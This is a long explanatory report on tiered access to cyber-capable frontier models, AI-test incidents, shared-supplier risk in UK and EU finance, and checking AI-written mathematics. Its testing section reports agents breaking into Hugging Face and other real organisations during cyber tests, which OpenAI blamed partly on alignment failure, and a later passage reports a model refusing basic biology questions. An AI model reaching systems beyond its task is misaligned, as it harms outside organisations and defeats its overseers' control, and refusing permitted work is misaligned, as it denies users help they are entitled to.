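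In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. In August OpenAI added two tiers to its equivalent, Daybreak, and announced partnerships with 16 security vendors, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. The table is based on the developers' own rules, as given in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and an OpenAI help page.

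| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | What stays restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response and confirming flaws, with models up to Mythos 5.2 | Simulated attacks |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised simulated attacks and writing exploits | Tests of high-risk safety systems |
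| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Physical damage and mass destruction of data |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work on models such as GPT-6 Sol | Astra's usual safeguards remain, and there are no specialised cyber models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on Astra | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

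According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were. Anthropic measured the effect of such safeguards by having another model, Opus 5.5, attempt ten simulated attacks five times each. For an ordinary customer, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and 34 succeeded, the same rate as with no safeguards.

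In this test, Red Team Access removed the technical barrier entirely. Protection depended on Anthropic admitting the right people and watching what they did, which is why Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep records of their use. The result for Defense Access is harder to interpret because the test consisted of attacks. It doesn't show how often the safeguards interrupt analysts doing permitted work, which Anthropic acknowledges can happen.

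OpenAI withholds more from its lower tier. A Blue customer gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the same safeguards as everyone else on GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies decide on applications themselves, except that Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

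Large banks were among the first to benefit. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, and Anthropic invited Fifth Third, another US bank, in June, according to PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026). Small banks may benefit indirectly, through their suppliers. Asset Servicing Times' *FIS and Anthropic extend partnership* reported that FIS, which supplies technology to financial firms, is using Mythos 5 to scan its own systems. Any flaws it fixes will no longer threaten its customers.

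Anthropic recommends Defense Access for most utilities, because operating critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify for the top tier. It aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days. In October it started a programme that sends engineers to help secure operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. OpenAI promised $1 billion to water utilities, grid operators, local governments, community banks and others that can't afford its tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* noted that this is credits, access and training rather than cash. The programme starts in the United States, and according to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, applying guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

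Smaller firms can apply for the lower tiers, and Mythos 5.2 costs about two thirds less per token than Mythos Preview did. But from 15 December Anthropic requires even Defense Access members to use sign-in methods that resist phishing, and bans the long-lived keys that many programs use to connect to its models. A firm with no security staff is more likely to hire a security company. That company needs Anthropic's approval for each service it sells, and Anthropic does not yet approve products in which the customer can prompt the model directly.

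Allied governments have less certain access. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly received Mythos Preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). BT became the first British company to publicly join Project Glasswing, according to *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (Hale, 2026). Two days after that report, the US order suspended Mythos 5. An unofficial guide, mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, says that in September only US organisations could get its successor, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's current rules state no limit by country, but a foreign agency that wants Specialized Access must accept that US officials will help review it. American agencies have an easier route. Vetted public-sector teams can use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's US government cloud, and OpenAI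 approves every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue at half price.

### Whether restriction leaves the weakest exposed

In May, Anthropic's main argument for restriction was that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from causing severe harm with such a model. Restriction can also help organisations outside Glasswing. If Microsoft uses the model to fix Windows, a water company that is not a member still gets the patch. Starting with organisations whose code many others run therefore protects more people than starting with the users of that code. Quartz reported that Anthropic also began letting partners share their findings with regulators, industry groups and the public. If thousands of organisations had received the model in April, maintainers who were already asking for fewer reports would have received many more.

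But a patch protects only those who can install it. A utility may run old controllers that the manufacturer no longer updates, or that can't be patched without stopping the plant. It may also use custom software from a contractor, which no Glasswing partner would have reason to scan. The vendor HaystackID raised this objection in a newsletter, writing that defenders outside Glasswing face the same threats without access to the tool.

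Anthropic's own estimates support this complaint. In June it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 firms had Mythos that month, according to Fortune (2026), or at most one in a thousand of those expected to need such tools. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards. If that is right, restriction gives defenders a head start of at most a year, and only if they have access.

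The complaint was strongest in the summer, when a utility outside Glasswing had no way to get Mythos. Since October most defenders have been able to apply, and for many of them a shortage of staff is now a bigger problem than access. After Mythos found flaws in Bank of America's systems, the bank hired 1,000 contractors to help patch them, in addition to the 3,000 people it already had in that area. According to TechRadar's *Bank of America had to hire 1,000 contractors to patch software flaws*, the bank's chief executive said it had spent "a couple hundred million plus" on fixing bugs and on regulatory issues. That sum, including the regulatory part, is roughly a fifth of what OpenAI has promised to all the defenders in its programme.

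Critical infrastructure organisations have long lacked the budget, staff and time for cyber defence, as Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) noted. A town water company with one IT employee could do little with a list of 500 flaws, so it may benefit more from Anthropic's visiting engineers than from the model.

### Tests that reached real organisations

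The models can also harm people who never use them. A developer has to measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing it, and often does so with some safeguards switched off. In several of these tests in 2026, the model gained access to a real organisation's systems.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over a weekend in July. Hugging Face discovered and contained the intrusion itself, told the police, and published a notice on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but could not tell whose, even after reconstructing more than 17,000 recorded events, a figure reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI identified its models as the source five days after the notice, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

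OpenAI first said that the agents were only trying to solve the test they had been given. Hugging Face broadly agreed in its own report. One of its employees told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and its chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Hugging Face still had to respond as it would to a criminal, because it couldn't know the motive during the attack.

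OpenAI was more critical of itself in its full report on 26 August. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI blamed a systemic failure of both security and alignment (the effort to make a model act as its developer intends). The behaviour had emerged in its research environment in May, more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) added that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings, and that the agents had also reached other outside systems. OpenAI later paused some of its training because of the breach.

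Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the attack at OpenAI's request and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The groups could therefore check OpenAI's account of the attack, but not its account of the warnings it had missed in the weeks before.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations in tests dating back to April. The public learned of the earliest tests about three months late, compared with less than two weeks for the Hugging Face breach. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic's tests had been misconfigured, which is a fault in the setup, whereas OpenAI also blamed its models' behaviour.

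In a further incident, one of OpenAI's agents reached an Australian Medicare portal. Tests run with the contractor Irregular also led to incidents involving models from Meta and Google. OpenAI said its own incidents involving Irregular and AISI were separate from the Hugging Face breach, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

Competing developers share Irregular as a supplier. If it makes the same mistake in several test environments, models from different companies can get out in the same way, which is a common-mode failure even though the models have little in common. Developers also share test material. The July agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks developed with Anthropic's support. Sharing a contractor can also make testing safer, because a contractor that finds a leak while working for one developer can close it for the others,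 but only if its contracts let it warn them.

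## Banks, insurers and the rules for shared suppliers

Banks and insurers depend on each other as well as on their suppliers. If one bank can't make its payments, the firms waiting for the money may miss theirs. The UK and the European Union therefore let financial regulators oversee some shared suppliers directly. Lawmakers designed these powers mainly for cloud computing and other outsourced technology, and regulators are now working out how well the powers fit AI models.

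### What financial firms use models for

The best UK figures come from a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in October 2026. Firms use AI mostly for internal work. Operations and IT account for about 31% of the AI systems they reported, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) also found that four of the industry's five most common uses were back-office tasks. Of the firms it surveyed, 79% were at least piloting AI to automate processes.

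Firms are more cautious about credit, trading, claims and payments. 80% of firms in the UK survey had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

A model can still influence these decisions without making them. It might extract an applicant's income from bank statements, summarise company news for a trader or flag a suspicious payment. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) describes a language model spotting a worsening injury in a claim note months before the payments rise. In each case a person makes the final decision but may rely on the model for the facts.

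Firms also buy more of their AI from outside suppliers. The table compares the 2026 figures with those in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. Foundation models, which include frontier models, are large models that developers adapt to many tasks.

| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
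| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI uses based on foundation models (2024) or generative AI (2026) | 17% | 56% |
| Share of AI uses supplied by third parties | about 33% | 39% |
| Three largest cloud providers' share of supplier relationships | 73% | 79% |
| Three largest model providers' share of supplier relationships | 44% | 54% |

The increases are less certain than they look. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the respondents and questions changed between the surveys, and that most of the detailed 2026 findings come from only 105 firms. In the 2026 survey, third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated most important, and ten firms ran 62% of those systems. A failure at one large model provider could therefore do much of its damage through a few big institutions.

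### When a shared model stops

Suppose 30 mortgage lenders use the same model to read payslips and bank statements, and it goes offline on a busy Friday. Each lender has only enough staff to check a tenth of its applications by hand. The rest wait, and some buyers can't pay for their homes on the agreed date. The sellers needed that money to buy their next homes, so the delay spreads to people who never applied to any of these lenders.

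Blier-Wong points out that if several insurers use one model to interpret claim documents, losing access to it could delay payments at all of them. The worst time would be just after a storm, when claims are highest and the insurers would be competing for the same temporary staff.

The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models caused no known disruption of this kind, but firms' preparations are not reassuring. Respondents to the UK survey rated many of their cloud suppliers as highly critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested their plans for leaving them.

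A fallback can also disappear gradually. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' first questions, with a staffed call centre ready to take over. The better the assistant works, the more tempting it is to shrink the call centre. The firm's plan may still list the call centre as the fallback even after it has become too small to handle the calls.

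### When a shared model misleads many firms

Even when a shared model stays available, it can lead many firms to make the same mistake. Blier-Wong gives the example of a shared model that reads satellite images and misrepresents one type of building across several insurers' portfolios.

Suppose the model mistakes timber-framed houses with a brick facing for solid brick ones. Five insurers each cover 20,000 of these houses and charge £150 a year too little for the fire risk. Together they collect £15 million a year less than they should. An insurer often notices a mispriced risk when its competitors charge much more, but here they have made the same mistake. Fires are rare, so claims may take years to reveal it. A reinsurer, which insures the insurers, might cover all five, believing it had spread its risk.

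The insurers could lose different amounts because they cover different houses and combine the model's output with their own data and pricing methods, which may correct part of the error. Blier-Wong's paper reviews possible uses and risks, and the building example is not a recorded loss.

Sharing a model also makes errors easier to repair. If one insurer traces its fire losses to the brick facing and tells the developer, a single correction can help all five. The insurers would still have to adopt the new version, and some would have to refit the pricing models that use its output. With five separate models, each insurer would have to find and fix the errors in its own model, and some might never do so.

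But a correction can itself cause a shock. If an update raises the estimated flood risk in one region, several insurers may increase their reserves or reduce cover there at the same time. Even if the new estimate is right, a homeowner who loses one policy may be unable to find another. Insurers could soften the effect by running the old and new versions side by side before changing their prices.

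Markets can turn a shared misjudgement into a loss much faster. Suppose 50 fund managers use one model to summarise central-bank announcements, and it misreads an ambiguous sentence as a sign of higher interest rates. They all sell shares, prices fall, and funds that bought shares with borrowed money have to sell too, which pushes prices down further. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described a significant rise in hedge funds' use of borrowed money in share markets, so this forced selling could be large.

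Human approval may not prevent this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) warns that staff may begin to rubber-stamp a model's suggestions. If all 50 managers approve the same sale, prices fall just as they would if agents had traded on their own. But fund managers have different goals and sources of information, and some would see the lower prices as a chance to buy. There is little public evidence on which effect would be stronger. The AI Consortium, a forum of regulators and companies, planned to examine market contagion in a report due in 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

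### A theory of the shared loss

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) mathematically analyze the risk of running a fleet of AI agents on one foundation model. They work at the Federal Reserve, but the monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views. They measure the fleet's expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst few cases. Independent mistakes tend to average out as the fleet grows, but a fault in the shared model affects the whole fleet, so adding agents can't reduce the expected shortfall below a certain level.

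For example, suppose each agent has a 1% chance of making a £100 mistake in any month. If the mistakes are independent, the average loss per agent in the worst 1% of months is about £4.40 for a fleet of 100 and £1.30 for a fleet of 10,000. If a fault in the shared model also costs every agent £100 in 1% of months, the loss in the worst 1% of months is £100 per agent, whatever the size of the fleet.

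According to Nagaraj and Lee, separating agents can limit how far a problem spreads, but only preventing the fault or ending the shared exposure lowers the minimum risk. They also find that agents can create a common risk without a shared fault if they defer to each other more under stress. Deliberate attacks can make the problem worse. If an attack takes the same resources however many agents use the model, but the reward grows with their number, the most widely used model becomes the most attractive target.

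The monograph's strongest claim is that detection cannot replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. This assumes that review cannot intercept the harmful action, which might not be true of large payments if a bank held them for an hour before releasing them. The numbers in the monograph are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee leave fitting them to real deployments as an open problem. Their theory helps to sort remedies by what they could achieve in principle, but a regulator can't use it to work out how large the floor is for British banks, or whether lowering it would justify giving up a supplier that is more reliable than its rivals.

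### How the UK oversees critical third parties

A critical third party is a supplier that UK financial regulators oversee directly because many firms depend on it. Parliament created the regime in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* explains that a supplier qualifies only if its failure, or a disruption to its services, could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Having many customers is not enough, so a developer that supplied every UK bank with a model used only for drafting emails would probably not qualify.

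The Treasury makes the decision, generally after a recommendation from the regulators: the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the FCA. It consults the supplier and considers the evidence. The process should take about six months, although Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* notes that the timings are indicative. If the Treasury goes ahead, it makes regulations that name the legal entity. The regulators review the list regularly and can recommend removing a supplier.

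A designated supplier must identify and manage the risks to its critical services. It must also communicate openly and promptly with the regulators and its financial customers, especially during major incidents, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026). The regulators can demand information, investigate, and make and enforce rules, but they oversee only the systemic services the supplier provides to the financial sector.

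Each bank remains responsible for its own supplier checks, risk management and contingency plans. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports the FCA's position that a firm can't outsource responsibility to a technology vendor or a language model. This gives the bank a strong reason to choose suppliers carefully, but it may be responsible for risks it can't see. Reed and colleagues argue that knowledge of a model's weaknesses is scattered among the companies that build and adapt it, often because of commercial secrecy. They would keep the bank primarily responsible but regulate more of those companies. Microsoft, which is now a designated supplier, helped fund their research.

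### Who is on the list

The UK Treasury's first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026. *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (National Law Review, 2026) lists them as the UK-facing cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply services such as investment software and payment systems (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). At the start of December, none of the nine companies on the list was a stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

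Google is a partial exception because it develops frontier models and sells them through its designated cloud business. But the designation covers only particular systemic services, and the Treasury's example, "certain technology platforms", doesn't make clear whether these include a Gemini model used by a bank.

MPs had pressed the government to act sooner. In January the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the AI and cloud providers most critical to finance, and accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected that description in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). In April the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, criticised the Treasury's "apparent inertia", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial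 System* (2026). The committee welcomed the July designations but said the government might later need to add specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

The case for waiting is that most agents still only advise people, the cloud companies through which many banks reach their models are already on the list, and the government wants to keep the list short. The case for acting is that a developer can withdraw a model or change its behaviour even while the cloud company's machines run perfectly, and only the developer can explain such a change or warn of it in advance. The case for acting will become much stronger if banks begin to let models release payments or approve loans.

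A day after the first designations took effect, the government published its *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), which called for rapidly scaling AI across the whole sector. Promoting AI is compatible with designating shared suppliers if oversight makes those suppliers safer. Nagaraj and Lee's preferred remedy is to limit how many banks may rely on one model, but neither the designation rules nor the duties that follow do so.

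Designation would also give little protection against a foreign government. If UK regulators had been overseeing Anthropic in June, they could have asked how it planned to handle a sudden withdrawal, but they could not have cancelled the US order.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires each financial firm to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. For services that support critical or important functions, the firm must also have an exit plan and test it. The plan must show how the firm would move the work to another supplier, or bring it in-house, without disrupting its business. Shelby notes that AI supporting a financial service counts as technology under DORA, so these duties apply to models too.

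A bank may know that its fraud software uses a particular model, but not that 40 other banks have bought different software built on the same model. Supervisors can look for such overlaps by combining firms' registers, provided that each firm has correctly recorded the developer behind its vendor. From 2027, UK financial firms must also give regulators more detailed information about their suppliers, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*.

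The exit plans may be less useful in an emergency. A firm leaving a cloud company can often plan an orderly migration over months, but Anthropic's customers had a few hours at most in June. An exit plan for a model should include a substitute the firm can switch on the same day, even if it works less well.

DORA also provides for direct oversight of critical suppliers. European supervisory authorities choose these suppliers and had designated 19 by July 2026. In the UK, a government ministry chooses them. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control the European list gives regulators over cloud providers, even though it includes some European subsidiaries. Britain's list has the same weakness where a US parent company makes the important decisions.

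### When the model is available but has changed

UK rules require a bank to set an impact tolerance for each important service, meaning the greatest disruption it could accept. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen card payments for fraud and sets its tolerance at two hours without screening. The developer then updates the model, which still answers every request in half a second but now misses 8% of fraudulent payments instead of 5%. The bank remains well within its tolerance because the screening service never went down.

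An AI service can get worse without an outage, and the customer may have no warning. Shelby calls this silent degradation and argues that rules built around outages will systematically miss it. Blier-Wong notes that a developer can change how much computing power a model spends on reasoning without changing the version name customers see. If the developer reduces that computing power, a bank's earlier tests would overstate how well the current service works.

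The rules are more flexible than the example suggests. According to Shelby, a tolerance can cover the extent of a disruption as well as its duration, so the bank could count missing more than 6% of fraud as a failure. The PRA's separate guidance on model risk also covers models whose accuracy declines. The gap therefore comes largely from how firms apply the rules. Shelby argues that different departments usually handle model risk and continuity of service, and that they rarely share records. The paper supports this with reasoning and hypothetical cases but does not count real failures.

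The FCA has since found some evidence for the concern. In guidance published in October, it criticised firms that had not adapted their monitoring as their AI systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). It also told firms to keep fallback options, to understand any reliance on a single model, and to report significant AI failures and near misses, which they can do only if they notice them.

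The bank could check whether the model has become worse by testing it each night on a fresh sample of payments already known to be fraudulent. With 1,000 payments, a fall in the number caught from 950 to 920 would almost never happen by chance. With only 100 payments, a fall from 95 to 92 or lower would happen by chance about one night in eight, so the bank might dismiss a real change as noise. Even the larger test can't show whether the model has become worse at spotting new kinds of fraud, because it uses only past cases.

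The bank would also find the problem sooner if it knew when the model had changed. Designation would not guarantee notice, because a supplier's duty to communicate is strongest during major incidents, and a developer may see its update as an improvement rather than an incident. Lewis Silkin lists model updates among the terms firms are now negotiating with AI suppliers. A large bank may be able to insist on advance notice and continued access to the old version, but a small insurer that buys the same model through a software vendor probably can't.

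## Research that rests on models others cannot run

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, largely written by a model it had neither released nor named. Mathematicians could read the proofs but could not query the model. A bank mainly needs its model to keep working, but a researcher also needs others to be able to check the result, perhaps years later. Whether they can check it without the model depends on the kind of research.

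### The October release

The manuscripts cover 372 "result families" (groups of related papers). According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation and published the results it judged significant. An average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript claims a major advance towards the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a person who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest prizes in mathematics.

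OpenAI also released estimates of the computing used and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, but no prompts. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted the company to also publish the thousands of problems the model had failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). That list would show how selective the release was, though it would not help anyone check a particular proof.

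### What a formal proof establishes

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and leave routine steps to the reader. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author has to write out the theorem and its proof in full. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. Anyone can download the file and run this check. The check is the same whether a professor or an unreleased model wrote the proof, so nobody needs access to the model to verify it.

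A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. The file must also contain no unexpected axioms and no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. These checks are usually much less work than reading the whole proof, but they are easy to get wrong. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed them, and AI audits then found mistakes in 11. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) notes that a proof may also run only with a particular version of Lean's library.

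A valid Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 when *x* is 0, not 1 as it should. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct form, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was wrong.

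Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean result requires five. The researchers did not claim that the paper's argument was wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

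Mathematicians can trust a theorem before they can trust the explanation of it, but they need the explanation to solve other problems. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof was correct but had learned very little from it.

About 42% of the main results in the October release have Lean formalisations. To check the others, an expert has to follow the written argument and fill in whatever it leaves out. A reviewer can ask a colleague to explain a gap in a proof, but only OpenAI can query the model about a gap in one of these.

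### What checkers have found since

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae credited outside experts. The three withdrawals make up 0.4% of the 722 papers, but this is a poor estimate of the true error rate because experts had examined so few of them.

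Independent checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). *What the Machine Invented* (2026) surveyed 38 of the result families and labelled 19 as having formalised main results, but did not compile the Lean files. In Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, researchers said validating everything could take years.

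Other AI systems can do some of this work. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that OSVerify, a system for finding mistakes in proofs, found a significant error in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, and that human experts confirmed the errors. Some of the 11 may not belong to the October release. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the main conclusions survived revision, so the errors were in the arguments rather than the central claims.

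OSVerify ran on closed frontier models for this work. This dependence matters less when it reports an error, because an expert can confirm the error without rerunning the system. A report that finds no errors is harder to rely on. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes another case in which GPT-6 Pro repaired a flawed proof and three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that broke the repaired proof. Several AI approvals may therefore add little assurance if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

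Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. OpenAI had done something similar in August, when it published ten results with a formal proof for each, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). The best argument for releasing the rest is that other people can correct them or use their ideas, while if they stayed secret, only OpenAI could learn from them.

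Later in October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. Hindustan Times reported that the company was withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it. Mathematicians had complained about the flood of unchecked papers, but outsiders can't check a proof they can't see. Publishing early seems better, provided each manuscript clearly states how far anyone has verified it.

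The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI consulted, opposes any testing of closed models on advanced problems, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. It says the companies could get ahead of everyone else and create a two-tier system. Lean doesn't answer this more basic objection, because it lets outsiders check OpenAI's answers but not ask the model their own questions.

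### When the model makes choices inside an experiment

Laboratory science has no equivalent of the Lean kernel. Suppose a team looking for a new antibiotic uses a model to choose 200 compounds from a library of 10,000, decide which blurred microscope images to discard, and write the code that compares the remaining images. The team reports that one compound kills the bacteria and that the other 199 do not.

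Another laboratory can test the successful compound without the model. If the compound kills the bacteria, how the model selected it hardly matters. But the team might also claim that only one compound in 200 works, and that figure depends on which images the model discarded. To check the figure, the second laboratory needs the discarded images and the rule the model used to discard them, though the model may not have followed a clear rule.

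The more steps an analysis has, the less likely a repeat run is to make the same choice at every step. If each of ten independent steps has a 95% chance of matching the original, the chance that all ten match is only about 60%. Different choices can still lead to the same conclusion, and a strong result should hold when the choices vary. The team can test this by repeating the analysis with another model or with people making the choices.

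Research that relies on such models can also make it unclear who deserves credit for a discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A Copenhagen group said it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

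Both accounts can be true. "Helped to discover" leaves room for other people's work, and a model might identify something in a group's findings that the group had missed. But if the findings already contained the main idea, Claude's contribution would be much smaller than the announcement implied. Biochemists can test whether the enzymes work as claimed, but assigning credit would require comparing what the Copenhagen group knew, what it gave to Claude and what Claude added.

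Responsibility is just as hard to divide. If the biology turned out to be wrong, the mistake might lie in the group's findings, Claude's interpretation or Anthropic's decision to announce it, and each party could reasonably point to a step that another had controlled.

In a similar dispute among mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). OpenAI denied it. Alpöge works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, but that doesn't settle who is right. Checking a proof in Lean can't settle it either, because a formal proof doesn't record where its ideas came from.

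### Repeating a study after the model changes

A study can become impossible to repeat if the developer retires the model or removes it from the product the researchers used, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. A government can also make a study impossible to repeat, as happened with the stop-work orders at the US nuclear weapons laboratories. If the researchers saved the model's answers, other people can still check the analysis, but they can't test whether the model would give similar answers again or how it would respond to a slightly different question.

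The other danger is that a model changes while its name stays the same. The best-known early test is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first edition of the paper, they asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

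The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. A version that always answered "not prime" would therefore have scored zero, even if it was no worse at arithmetic than an earlier version that tended to answer "prime". Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 numbers that were not prime. On the combined set, accuracy fell from 84% in the earlier version to 51% in the later one, close to the 50% that a fixed answer would score. On the programming test, the June version often put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running as submitted. The tests therefore showed a large change in behaviour but were poor evidence that GPT-4 had become less capable. Even a formatting change can ruin a study if the researchers' software expects the old format.

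More recent evidence shows that a named model can change. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic said that technical errors had made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. In the worst hour, one error sent 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had not meant to change anything, so a researcher who recorded the model's name and the date would still have had no warning.

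### Biology questions that Fable 5 would not answer

Fable 5 is an example of a deliberate change. When Anthropic restored it in July, after it had been suspended under the US export-control order, users complained that it blocked basic biology questions. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quoted a reply in which Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests, but the reply was about coding.

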